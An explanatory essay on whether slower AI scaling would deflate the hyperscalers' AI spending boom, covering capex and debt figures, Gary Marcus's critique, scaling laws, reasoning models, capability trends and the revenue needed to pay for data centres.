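# Would a slowdown in AI scaling puncture the AI investment boom?

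## What is the AI investment boom betting on, and why might it depend on scaling?

The AI investment boom is the surge in spending on chips, data centres and power supply that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the money comes from four companies known as hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta (Facebook's parent). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined planned capital expenditure (capex), or spending on assets that last for years, at between $720 and $740 billion for 2026. Critics, of whom Gary Marcus is probably the best known, argue that this spending rests on a mistaken belief about how AI improves, and that prices will fall when investors abandon that belief.

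The belief concerns scaling, which means improving AI models by using more computing power ("compute"), more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Scaling became known for its results in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions or to work through a problem in steps. After training, the developer runs the model to answer users or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Training and inference both take up data centre capacity, but a developer has to pay for training before it can sell inference.

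An AI "slowdown" can mean three things. In a pretraining slowdown, each further increase in pretraining compute brings a smaller gain than the one before. In a capability slowdown, AI systems improve more slowly overall, whatever method their developers use. In a spending slowdown, investment in chips and data centres grows more slowly or falls. One may lead to the next, but not as automatically as commentators often assume. Pretraining could yield less while developers find gains elsewhere, for instance by letting a model compute for longer on each problem (inference-time scaling). Capability could stall while customers keep buying more of the AI that already exists. Spending can also fall for reasons unrelated to models. Fitzgerald notes that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned capex for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

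### The size of the bet

The four hyperscalers spent about $250 billion in 2024 and, according to their own results, roughly $410 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, they spent $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The table gives Fitzgerald's figures in billions of dollars, except for Microsoft's quarterly figure, which comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

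| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Morgan Stanley forecasts more than $1.2 trillion for a group of hyperscalers that also includes the software company Oracle, according to 董 (2026), in *AI“资本局*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

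Most of this spending buys equipment with a short life. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking gear, which have useful lives of about six years, and the rest on data centres, which last from seven to forty. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), puts worldwide AI capital spending at $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, or some $7.6 trillion over the six years. Lee and Greenbaum started from Wall Street's estimates of future sales at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, and worked out how many buildings and how much power those chips would require. The totals therefore reflect what investors in Nvidia already expect; they are not a forecast of demand and can't serve as evidence that the expectation is right.

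The split of compute between training and inference matters a good deal here, but outsiders know little about it because none of the four hyperscalers publishes one. Nvidia estimated in February 2024 that inference had accounted for about 40% of its data-centre revenue over the previous year, but that figure predates reasoning models and most agents (models that carry out a task over many steps using software tools), both of which use far more compute per request. Meta, for example, calls its personal agent, Muse, very compute-intensive to run and hopes to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Lee and Greenbaum argue that the mix has little effect on the industry's total spending requirement. It does affect when the industry recovers that spending, since inference earns revenue from chips already in place and a long training-heavy phase delays that revenue.

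That is reasonable, but it takes the build-out as given. If developers concluded that larger training runs were no longer worth the money, chips meant for training would need another use, while demand for inference would depend on what customers would pay for existing models. Many chips can be used for both training and inference, which would reduce the damage but not eliminate it.

Elsewhere, Lee and Greenbaum do allow for something like this when they ask whether buyers of cheaper compute would spend less or use more. Their baseline leans towards using more, in which case savings on chips go into bigger models and wider use, and total spending hardly changes. But they add that diminishing returns to compute could change this, so that cheaper chips reduce total spending. This is one fairly precise way the boom might depend on scaling.

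### Who pays

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for nearly all of this spending from the profits of search, advertising, shopping and software. Their free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capex, has since fallen quickly. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year before, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion that quarter, but it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, a gap of roughly $35 billion (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*). For 2027, Morgan Stanley forecasts about $1 trillion of operating cash flow and $1.2 trillion of capex.

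Borrowing fills much of the gap. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve examined this financing closely for the first time. It found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times the total for 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such debt made up around 31% of the year's bond issues by nonfinancial companies with strong credit, up from less than 6% in 2023. Lenders have also begun to charge higher interest on it. Moltzen reports that Oracle is paying 8.65% and Meta 7.35% on bonds due in 2046.

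The debt figures leave out a larger sum. Seven big technology companies have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have yet to start and made over $2 trillion in other commitments. Some of these commitments are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity, and some are guarantees to make up the difference if an asset loses more value than expected. The Fed cautions that these are undiscounted maximum amounts and not directly comparable with debt, so adding them to the bonds would overstate what the companies owe. Still, a company cannot cancel a signed lease as easily as it can postpone an order for chips.

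The companies have also started selling shares to raise money. Alphabet announced a share sale in June 2026 that grew to about $84.75 billion, including $10 billion from Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, according to Tech Times' *Alphabet Raises $84.75 Billion To Feed Its AI Compute Hunger* (2026). Alphabet had been spending over $60 billion a year buying back its own shares, but has stopped. Meta followed in October with an offering of about $35 billion and plans to sell up to $60 billion more from 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026).

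All this makes outside investors' beliefs matter more, because a company that sells bonds and shares every few months has to keep persuading them, while one that builds out of its own profits can ignore sceptics for years.

### Why the buyers say they spend

The chief executives have mostly argued that spending too little is riskier than spending too much. On an earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet told analysts that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being late to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). Satya Nadella of Microsoft, by contrast, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that he expected the industry to overbuild and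 looked forward to leasing the capacity cheaply in 2027 and 2028.

So far, the glut has not arrived when Nadella expected it to. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", in a quarter when revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew 48%. Microsoft has committed to $329 billion of leases that have not yet begun, more than any other hyperscaler, according to Morgan Stanley.

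Pichai's and Zuckerberg's reasoning can hold up even if scaling disappoints somewhat. A company that thinks the prize is enormous, and that missing it would be ruinous, will build even if its chance of success is modest. But each company is considering only its own position. If all of them build as insurance against being late, the industry can end up with far more capacity than customers want, even though no single company has made an obvious mistake.

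By late 2026, companies were making a more ordinary case to investors. Amazon's management talked about businesses moving their computing to its cloud division, AWS, which it believes can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald, who tallies mentions of superintelligence, counted none for Amazon or Google.

OpenAI, by contrast, has no older business to fund its spending. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he thought investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. He also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time, and said OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. Within two months the company had signed deals for an estimated $1 trillion of computing power, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA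 Davidson, said OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". That November Altman put the total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to The Verge's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talked about how it will pay*. He expected annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of the year and reach hundreds of billions by 2030.

OpenAI has since lowered its target, and in February 2026 it was telling investors to expect around $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Futurism described this as well under half the original commitment, but that comparison is a little unfair because the two totals cover different periods. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year and $600 billion over five years is $120 billion, a cut of about a third. Even the smaller plan needs revenue to grow many times over, which seems unlikely unless the models become much more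 useful.

### Marcus's argument

Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, has made the opposing case since well before most of this money was spent. His full argument has five steps.

1. Valuations assume that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will turn into artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI as capable and resourceful as a person) if companies keep scaling them.
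2. Scaling brings diminishing returns, and it leaves the models' errors unsolved, above all "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact.
3. Rival developers end up in more or less the same place, so nobody has a lasting technical lead.
4. Companies with interchangeable products compete on price, and because chips are expensive, profits stay low.
5. Investors notice, and prices fall.

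The emphasis of the argument has changed since August 2023, when it was mainly about errors and revenue. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, Marcus compared rumoured sales of hundreds of millions of dollars with valuations based on trillion-dollar markets, and argued that customers would lose heart if hallucinations could not be fixed. He granted that revenue could grow a thousandfold but called this "mighty speculative", and he doubted that OpenAI could live up to a valuation of $29 billion. That doubt now looks wrong. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had an annualised revenue of more than $20 billion, or between 20 and 200 times the rumoured sales he cited.

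Diminishing returns became the main concern in November 2024, after press reports that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had improved less than its predecessors. In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus treated the reports as proof that scaling was running out. He also put all five steps of the argument together for the first time, arguing that models would become a commodity, price wars would hold revenue down, and the bubble might "burst quickly".

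By June 2026, Marcus's argument rested mainly on market structure, though it still included unsolved errors. Ma (2026), in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, reports a *Financial Times* opinion piece in which Marcus compared AI companies to airlines, with their thin margins, fierce competition, high costs and dependence on hardware that others make. He pointed to American companies switching to cheaper Chinese models, and warned that more efficient rivals could displace models that need so many expensive chips.

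Only the claim about diminishing returns is about a slowdown, and it covers only scaling as Marcus defines it, which is adding data and compute "without making fundamental architectural changes". He could therefore be right about pretraining while AI systems kept improving quickly by other means. An investor who bought shares expecting better AI would have no reason to care which method produced it. The technical claim would damage valuations only if it extended to a slowdown in AI capabilities.

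The opening claim, about what investors assume when they value AI companies, doesn't require a slowdown either. It fits some companies much better than others. OpenAI's commitments are hard to justify without a large further advance. Microsoft and Amazon already have cloud customers waiting for capacity, and a shareholder could hold either stock without having thought about AGI.

A slowdown in capabilities would make it easier for rival AI companies to converge, because followers could catch up with the leaders. But rivals can also converge while capabilities are improving quickly, if techniques spread fast enough that each lead lasts only a few months. Ma cites security researchers who found that the Chinese company Zhipu could match American models at finding software bugs, though OpenAI and Anthropic kept their lead at other tasks.

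Price wars could destroy profits even while models improve quickly. Each release would push down the price of the previous one, and developers would have to pay for the next model before recovering the cost of the last. Similarly, aircraft improved for decades, but passengers captured most of the benefit.

The evidence for a price war in mid-2026 was mixed. Microsoft was considering cheaper open models as alternatives to OpenAI's and Anthropic's, as Marcus would predict. But it was also moving Copilot Cowork, its workplace agent, to usage-based pricing because heavy users had become so expensive to serve. Companies in a price war do not usually pass their costs on.

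A price war would not affect all companies equally. Hyperscalers rent computing power to many of the competing developers, and cheap models might fill their data centres faster than expensive ones would. But hyperscalers could lose money later if developers with thin margins cannot pay for the capacity they have reserved. A capability slowdown might even help developers, who could spend less on training the next model and earn money from the current one for longer, provided that customers were still willing to pay for it.

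## Has scaling slowed, and what took over from pretraining?

Pretraining brings diminishing returns even when it goes as planned. Developers track progress by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to the next word, "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many words. If the model typically gives the right word a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69; at 25%, it is 1.39.

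In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of training compute, as long as the model and its data grow along with it. In their experiments the relation was roughly

L = a × C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss, C is compute and a is a constant. With this exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Suppose a $10 million training run reaches a loss of 3.00. A $100 million run would then reach 2.67, a $1 billion run 2.38 and a $10 billion run 2.12. The first 11% costs an extra $90 million and the third costs an extra $9 billion. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Later versions of the law add a floor, because no model can predict every word, and gains shrink further as the loss gets close to it.

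So both sides accept diminishing returns in this sense. They disagree about whether newer models have fallen short of the curve and whether the next tenfold increase is worth its price.

The price question is hard because loss is a poor guide to usefulness. OpenAI released its models' losses for the first time in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an article by its chief scientist. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. This means the typical probability that the models gave to the right piece of text rose from 37% to 40% to 47%, which looks small for such a large difference in ability. Part of the explanation may be that errors multiply over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time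 completes a hundred-step task about 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it about 90% of the time. But a model can also lower its loss by learning obscure facts that no customer would pay for.

### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then published similar reports about a Gemini model at Google and the largest Claude 3.5 model at Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, said on a podcast that developers were adding chips at the same rate as before but no longer getting the same improvement in intelligence. His remark is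 somewhat more credible because he had large investments in AI and so had reason to say the opposite.

Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people had predicted a wall at every stage and that he expected scaling to continue, though he could not be certain. Pichai was more guarded that December, saying that the low-hanging fruit was gone and the hill was getting steeper.

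Outsiders could not tell why the returns had disappointed. Most people blamed a shortage of good text, but Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) points out that the public evidence was equally consistent with more good text no longer helping much. Developers might be able to fix a shortage, for instance by having models write training data, but they would find it harder to fix diminishing returns from good text.

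OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It cost customers 15 times as much as GPT-4o for each token (a word or piece of a word) they sent and 10 times as much for each token it produced, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he thought OpenAI considered the model "a big disaster" and worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

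tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates how test scores rise with pretraining compute, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's compute, did as well as that trend implied or slightly better. This suggests that scaling may still have worked as expected but had become bad value for money.

OpenAI's loss figures mostly support the 2024 reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Even GPT-4.5's loss was only about 4% lower than GPT-4's. The formula above predicts an 11% drop, but its exponent comes from web text and OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so the gap doesn't prove that the scaling law failed.

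### Reasoning models and agents

Reinforcement learning kept improving OpenAI's models while its pretraining stood still. To train a reasoning model, developers start with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions with known solutions or programs that must pass tests. The model attempts each problem many times, working step by step. Software checks the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to make successful lines of reasoning more likely. After many rounds, the model gets better at checking its work and dropping approaches that are failing. This process requires much less new human writing than pretraining does.

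Such a model also gives better answers when it has longer to work, either by writing out more steps or by producing many answers and picking the most common one. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did both in September 2024. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each and 83% by taking the most common answer from 64 attempts. That December its successor, o3, scored 76% on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI test, and 88% with 172 times the compute.

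Inference-time scaling therefore also has steeply diminishing returns. But it has a commercial advantage, because customers can pay for the extra computing only on hard problems, whereas a developer has to pay for a bigger pretraining run before anyone knows what it is worth.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, gives figures that show how much progress came from outside pretraining. The figures are scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

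| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher, while GPT-4.5, with a far larger pretraining run, scored only 10 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates this effect in reasoning models that anyone can download. With pretraining loss held fixed, they improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies.

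Agents build on reasoning models by running them in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching files or running a test. Ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Agents use so much compute because each step runs the model again, usually over a longer record of what has happened so far.

### Huang's three scaling laws

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, turned these developments into a sales pitch. At the CES trade show in January 2025, he described scaling laws for pretraining, post-training (reinforcement learning and any other training after pretraining) and inference-time scaling, which he called "test-time" scaling. Each would raise demand for chips. Pretraining needs larger runs, and reinforcement learning needs models to produce and check huge numbers of attempts. Inference-time scaling multiplies the computing needed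 for each answer, and that demand grows with the number of users. In March 2025, Huang said AI needed easily 100 times more computation than the industry had thought a year earlier.

Nvidia sells most of those chips, so Huang has an obvious interest in the theory that every route to better AI requires more of them. The growth of agents has since shown that he was right about the direction. But "law" is too strong a word for two of the three. Researchers have tested the pretraining law in published experiments across many orders of magnitude, while the evidence for the others consists largely of companies' charts of their own models.

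Some of the early gains from reinforcement learning also came from scaling up from a small base. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Tripling post-training compute therefore added very little to the total. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. It concluded that growth near the current pace could not last much more than a year, because post-training would by then make up a large share of total training compute. Larger post-training runs would be good for Nvidia's sales but would make each further improvement more expensive.

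### What GPT-5 tested

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people judged scaling by it. They had hoped for a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*. Earlier generations had each used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure training compute) to continue that pattern.

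GPT-5 was a family of models, with software that sent harder questions to a slower reasoning version. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford found that testers he trusted saw an incremental improvement. The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed little change in mathematical work. The improvement also looked smaller because paying users had already had o3 for four months, so much of the progress since GPT-4 was no longer new to them. AI shares fell briefly later that month, for several reasons.

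GPT-5 is weak evidence about pretraining because, according to Epoch AI, it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. In Epoch's rough illustration, reasoning techniques cut the pretraining cost of matching a given model from $200 million to $20 million, with post-training spending unchanged at $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, while Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding.

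OpenAI's choice of a smaller training run for GPT-5 shows that it thought at the time that the next dollar would improve the model more if spent on post-training, but not what a larger run would have achieved. Epoch expected this to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI keeps such figures secret, so nobody outside the company can say whether the prediction came true.

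Progress in pretraining has picked up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss, which it measures on different data, stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025 and had fallen to 0.237 by November 2026, in Claude Fable 5.2. An unreleased model has reached 0.225.

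The size of OpenAI's improvement is in doubt. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. A more basic limitation is that the charts plot loss against time. Without a plot against training compute, which Raschka would like to see, nobody can tell whether OpenAI used more compute to move further along the old curve or found a better one. The figures do show that pretraining had not stopped for good in 2024.

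### Progress in late 2026

None of the main measures shows a capability slowdown. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The best score was about 154 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, a gain of about 20 points against a trend of about 14 a year. The comparison is approximate because Epoch revises past scores as it adds tests.

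METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has reached as much as 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis of earlier results with more uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low.

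Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from using AI in its own research. This is evidence against both an acceleration and a slowdown at one company.

The more serious objection is that tests overstate what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's work with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that staff give to AI. The projected horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. From the companies' data, Naam estimates about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The two measures are not quite comparable, because real tasks are messier and staff may hand over some that nobody could finish. But a gap of more than a hundredfold matters to anyone who expects businesses to pay for whole jobs. Naam also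 finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected.

METR found a similar weakness in work that requires judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is roughly what one would expect if reinforcement learning drove the gains, since it works best where a computer can check the answer.

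The speed-up may also have been a one-time jump. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous thread that is still being updated, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that neither has doubled again. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with Anthropic's research and has found no strong diminishing returns so far. The reinforcement learning explanation gives less reason to expect another speed-up in 2027, because a company can adopt the method only once.

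Marcus, by contrast, wrote after Meta's disappointing Llama 4 that "scaling has run out", in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* (Marcus, 2025). He has since argued that pure scaling ended around 2024 and that later gains came from adding software tools, such as programs that run code, to the language models. He has a good case that pure scaling ended, at least for OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. Tools also explain much of what agents can do, since an agent could not edit a file or run a test without them.

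Tools can't explain o1's large gains in mathematics, because o1 didn't use any. Those gains came from more training and longer computation, which still use chips to produce better answers. The fall in pretraining loss during 2026 is also awkward for Marcus, because tools don't affect it. He could reply that better algorithms caused the fall, and the best evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

### How much progress needs bigger data centres?

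In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to an OpenAI proposal that developers limit themselves by pretraining loss until they can monitor their models better. He objected that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. He also wrote, in passing, that algorithmic progress, meaning better results from the same compute, had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, used fewer than 10^26 FLOPs, less than a tenth of what the old trend implied for GPT-5 a year earlier.

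The disclosure covers only "most" models, and the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Even so, it counts strongly against the idea that AI must stall when training runs stop growing. McCandlish, also now at Anthropic, expects progress could speed up without much larger runs as AI takes over more of the research, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

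Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOPs in a single training run. If so, giant training runs would be a poor reason to invest in giant data centres. Competitors can also copy algorithmic advances more easily than they can replicate a data centre, which supports Marcus's economic argument more than his technical one.

Kaplan nevertheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Epoch estimates, for example, that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for its main model probably shrank.

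Some algorithmic advances may also yield most of their benefit only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 91% of the efficiency gains it estimates to two innovations whose benefits grow with compute: the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. In one comparison, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works like this, a company that stopped adding compute would soon see its algorithms improve more slowly too.

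That condition may not hold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOPs and that the headline result extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond that. Epoch credits better data more for the latest gains, because capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that some methods need scale but expects the effect to be small if companies measure it, as they probably do, every few months and near the scale they already use.

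Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, an explanation closer to the case hyperscalers make to investors. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has published an estimate of how much more slowly its models would improve with half the compute.

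## How much revenue must the spending earn, and what would slower progress do to it?

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has published the best-known estimate of how much revenue AI must generate to pay for its data centres. He starts with Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its latest yearly pace, which is roughly what the world spends on AI chips. He doubles it because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubles the result to give the companies that rent out the chips and sell AI products a gross margin of 50%, meaning that half of what customers pay is left after computing costs.

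Nvidia was selling about $50 billion of these chips a year in September 2023, so the required revenue was $200 billion. That figure had tripled to $600 billion by June 2024, when Cahn wrote *AI's $600B Question* for Sequoia Capital. His latest update, *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026), gives all the figures to date. The table shows them in billions of dollars, with the middle columns calculated backwards from his required revenue.

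| Date of estimate | Nvidia's yearly pace | Cost of data centres | Sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| June 2024 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| June 2025 | 210 | 420 | 840 |
| July 2026 | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Total | | 1,570 | 3,140 |

Cahn checks the last row by doubling the hyperscalers' expected data-centre capex for 2026, about $750 billion, which also gives $1.5 trillion. He gives the total only as roughly $3 trillion because a stricter calculation would use Nvidia's actual sales for each year.

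Cahn's $1.5 trillion is the revenue needed to pay for $750 billion of infrastructure spending. People often misread these numbers. For example, a TechCrunch article carried by StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, described the $1.5 trillion as infrastructure spending for 2026.

Another mistake is to compare the $3 trillion with a single year's sales, because the equipment can earn the money over its whole working life. Cahn encouraged this in 2024, when he subtracted a guess at yearly AI revenue from $600 billion and called the difference a $500 billion hole. The comparison becomes fair if spending stays level for long enough. If chips last five years and companies spend $750 billion every year, then by the fifth year they are running five years' worth of equipment. Each year's purchases need $300 billion of sales a year, so all five together need $1.5 trillion a year. The industry has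 not been spending at this rate for anywhere near five years.

### A payback example

Spread over five years, $3 trillion is $600 billion a year; over three years, it is $1 trillion a year. The growth this requires depends on starting revenue. For the whole industry, $200 billion a year is a convenient round number, but the two largest AI developers provide a firmer figure. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue multiplied up to a full year) was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The combined total is $131 billion.

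| Starting revenue | Yearly growth to reach $600 billion in three years | Yearly growth to reach $1 trillion in three years |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 44% | 71% |
| $131 billion | 66% | 97% |

The $131 billion understates the industry total because it leaves out products such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. But adding the hyperscalers' AI cloud sales would count some money twice, since the two developers are among the hyperscalers' biggest customers.

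Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, which is much faster growth than 66% or even 97%. But further spending raises the revenue required. If the hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, Cahn's method adds another $2 trillion to that requirement, and the five-year version of the example also needs about $1 trillion a year. The growth rates in the table are also slightly too low, because sales in the first two years fall short of the target and later years must make up the difference.

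Cahn expects the Nvidia-based method to increasingly understate the revenue needed, because it misses chips that Google and others design for themselves and because memory has become so expensive. But some of the capex supports businesses whose sales nobody counts as AI revenue. Meta, for example, uses its servers to choose which advertisements to show, and it reports the gains from better choices as advertising sales. The second doubling is also a judgment about profit. Without it, sales of about $1.6 trillion would recover the cost of the data centres but leave nothing for staff, research or shareholders.

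### How long do the chips last?

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, raised roughly this question of three years versus five. He accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits through depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over its expected useful life. He argued that Nvidia's chips and servers have a product cycle of two to three years, but the companies were assuming that servers would last up to six. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

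If 65% of $750 billion goes on servers, the same share as at Alphabet, that is about $490 billion of equipment. Depreciating it over six years costs about $81 billion a year. Depreciating it over three years costs about $163 billion a year, so reported annual profits are about $80 billion lower, although the companies have paid the same cash.

Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips stay useful that long, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still in heavy use. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, also said its older chips were fully booked.

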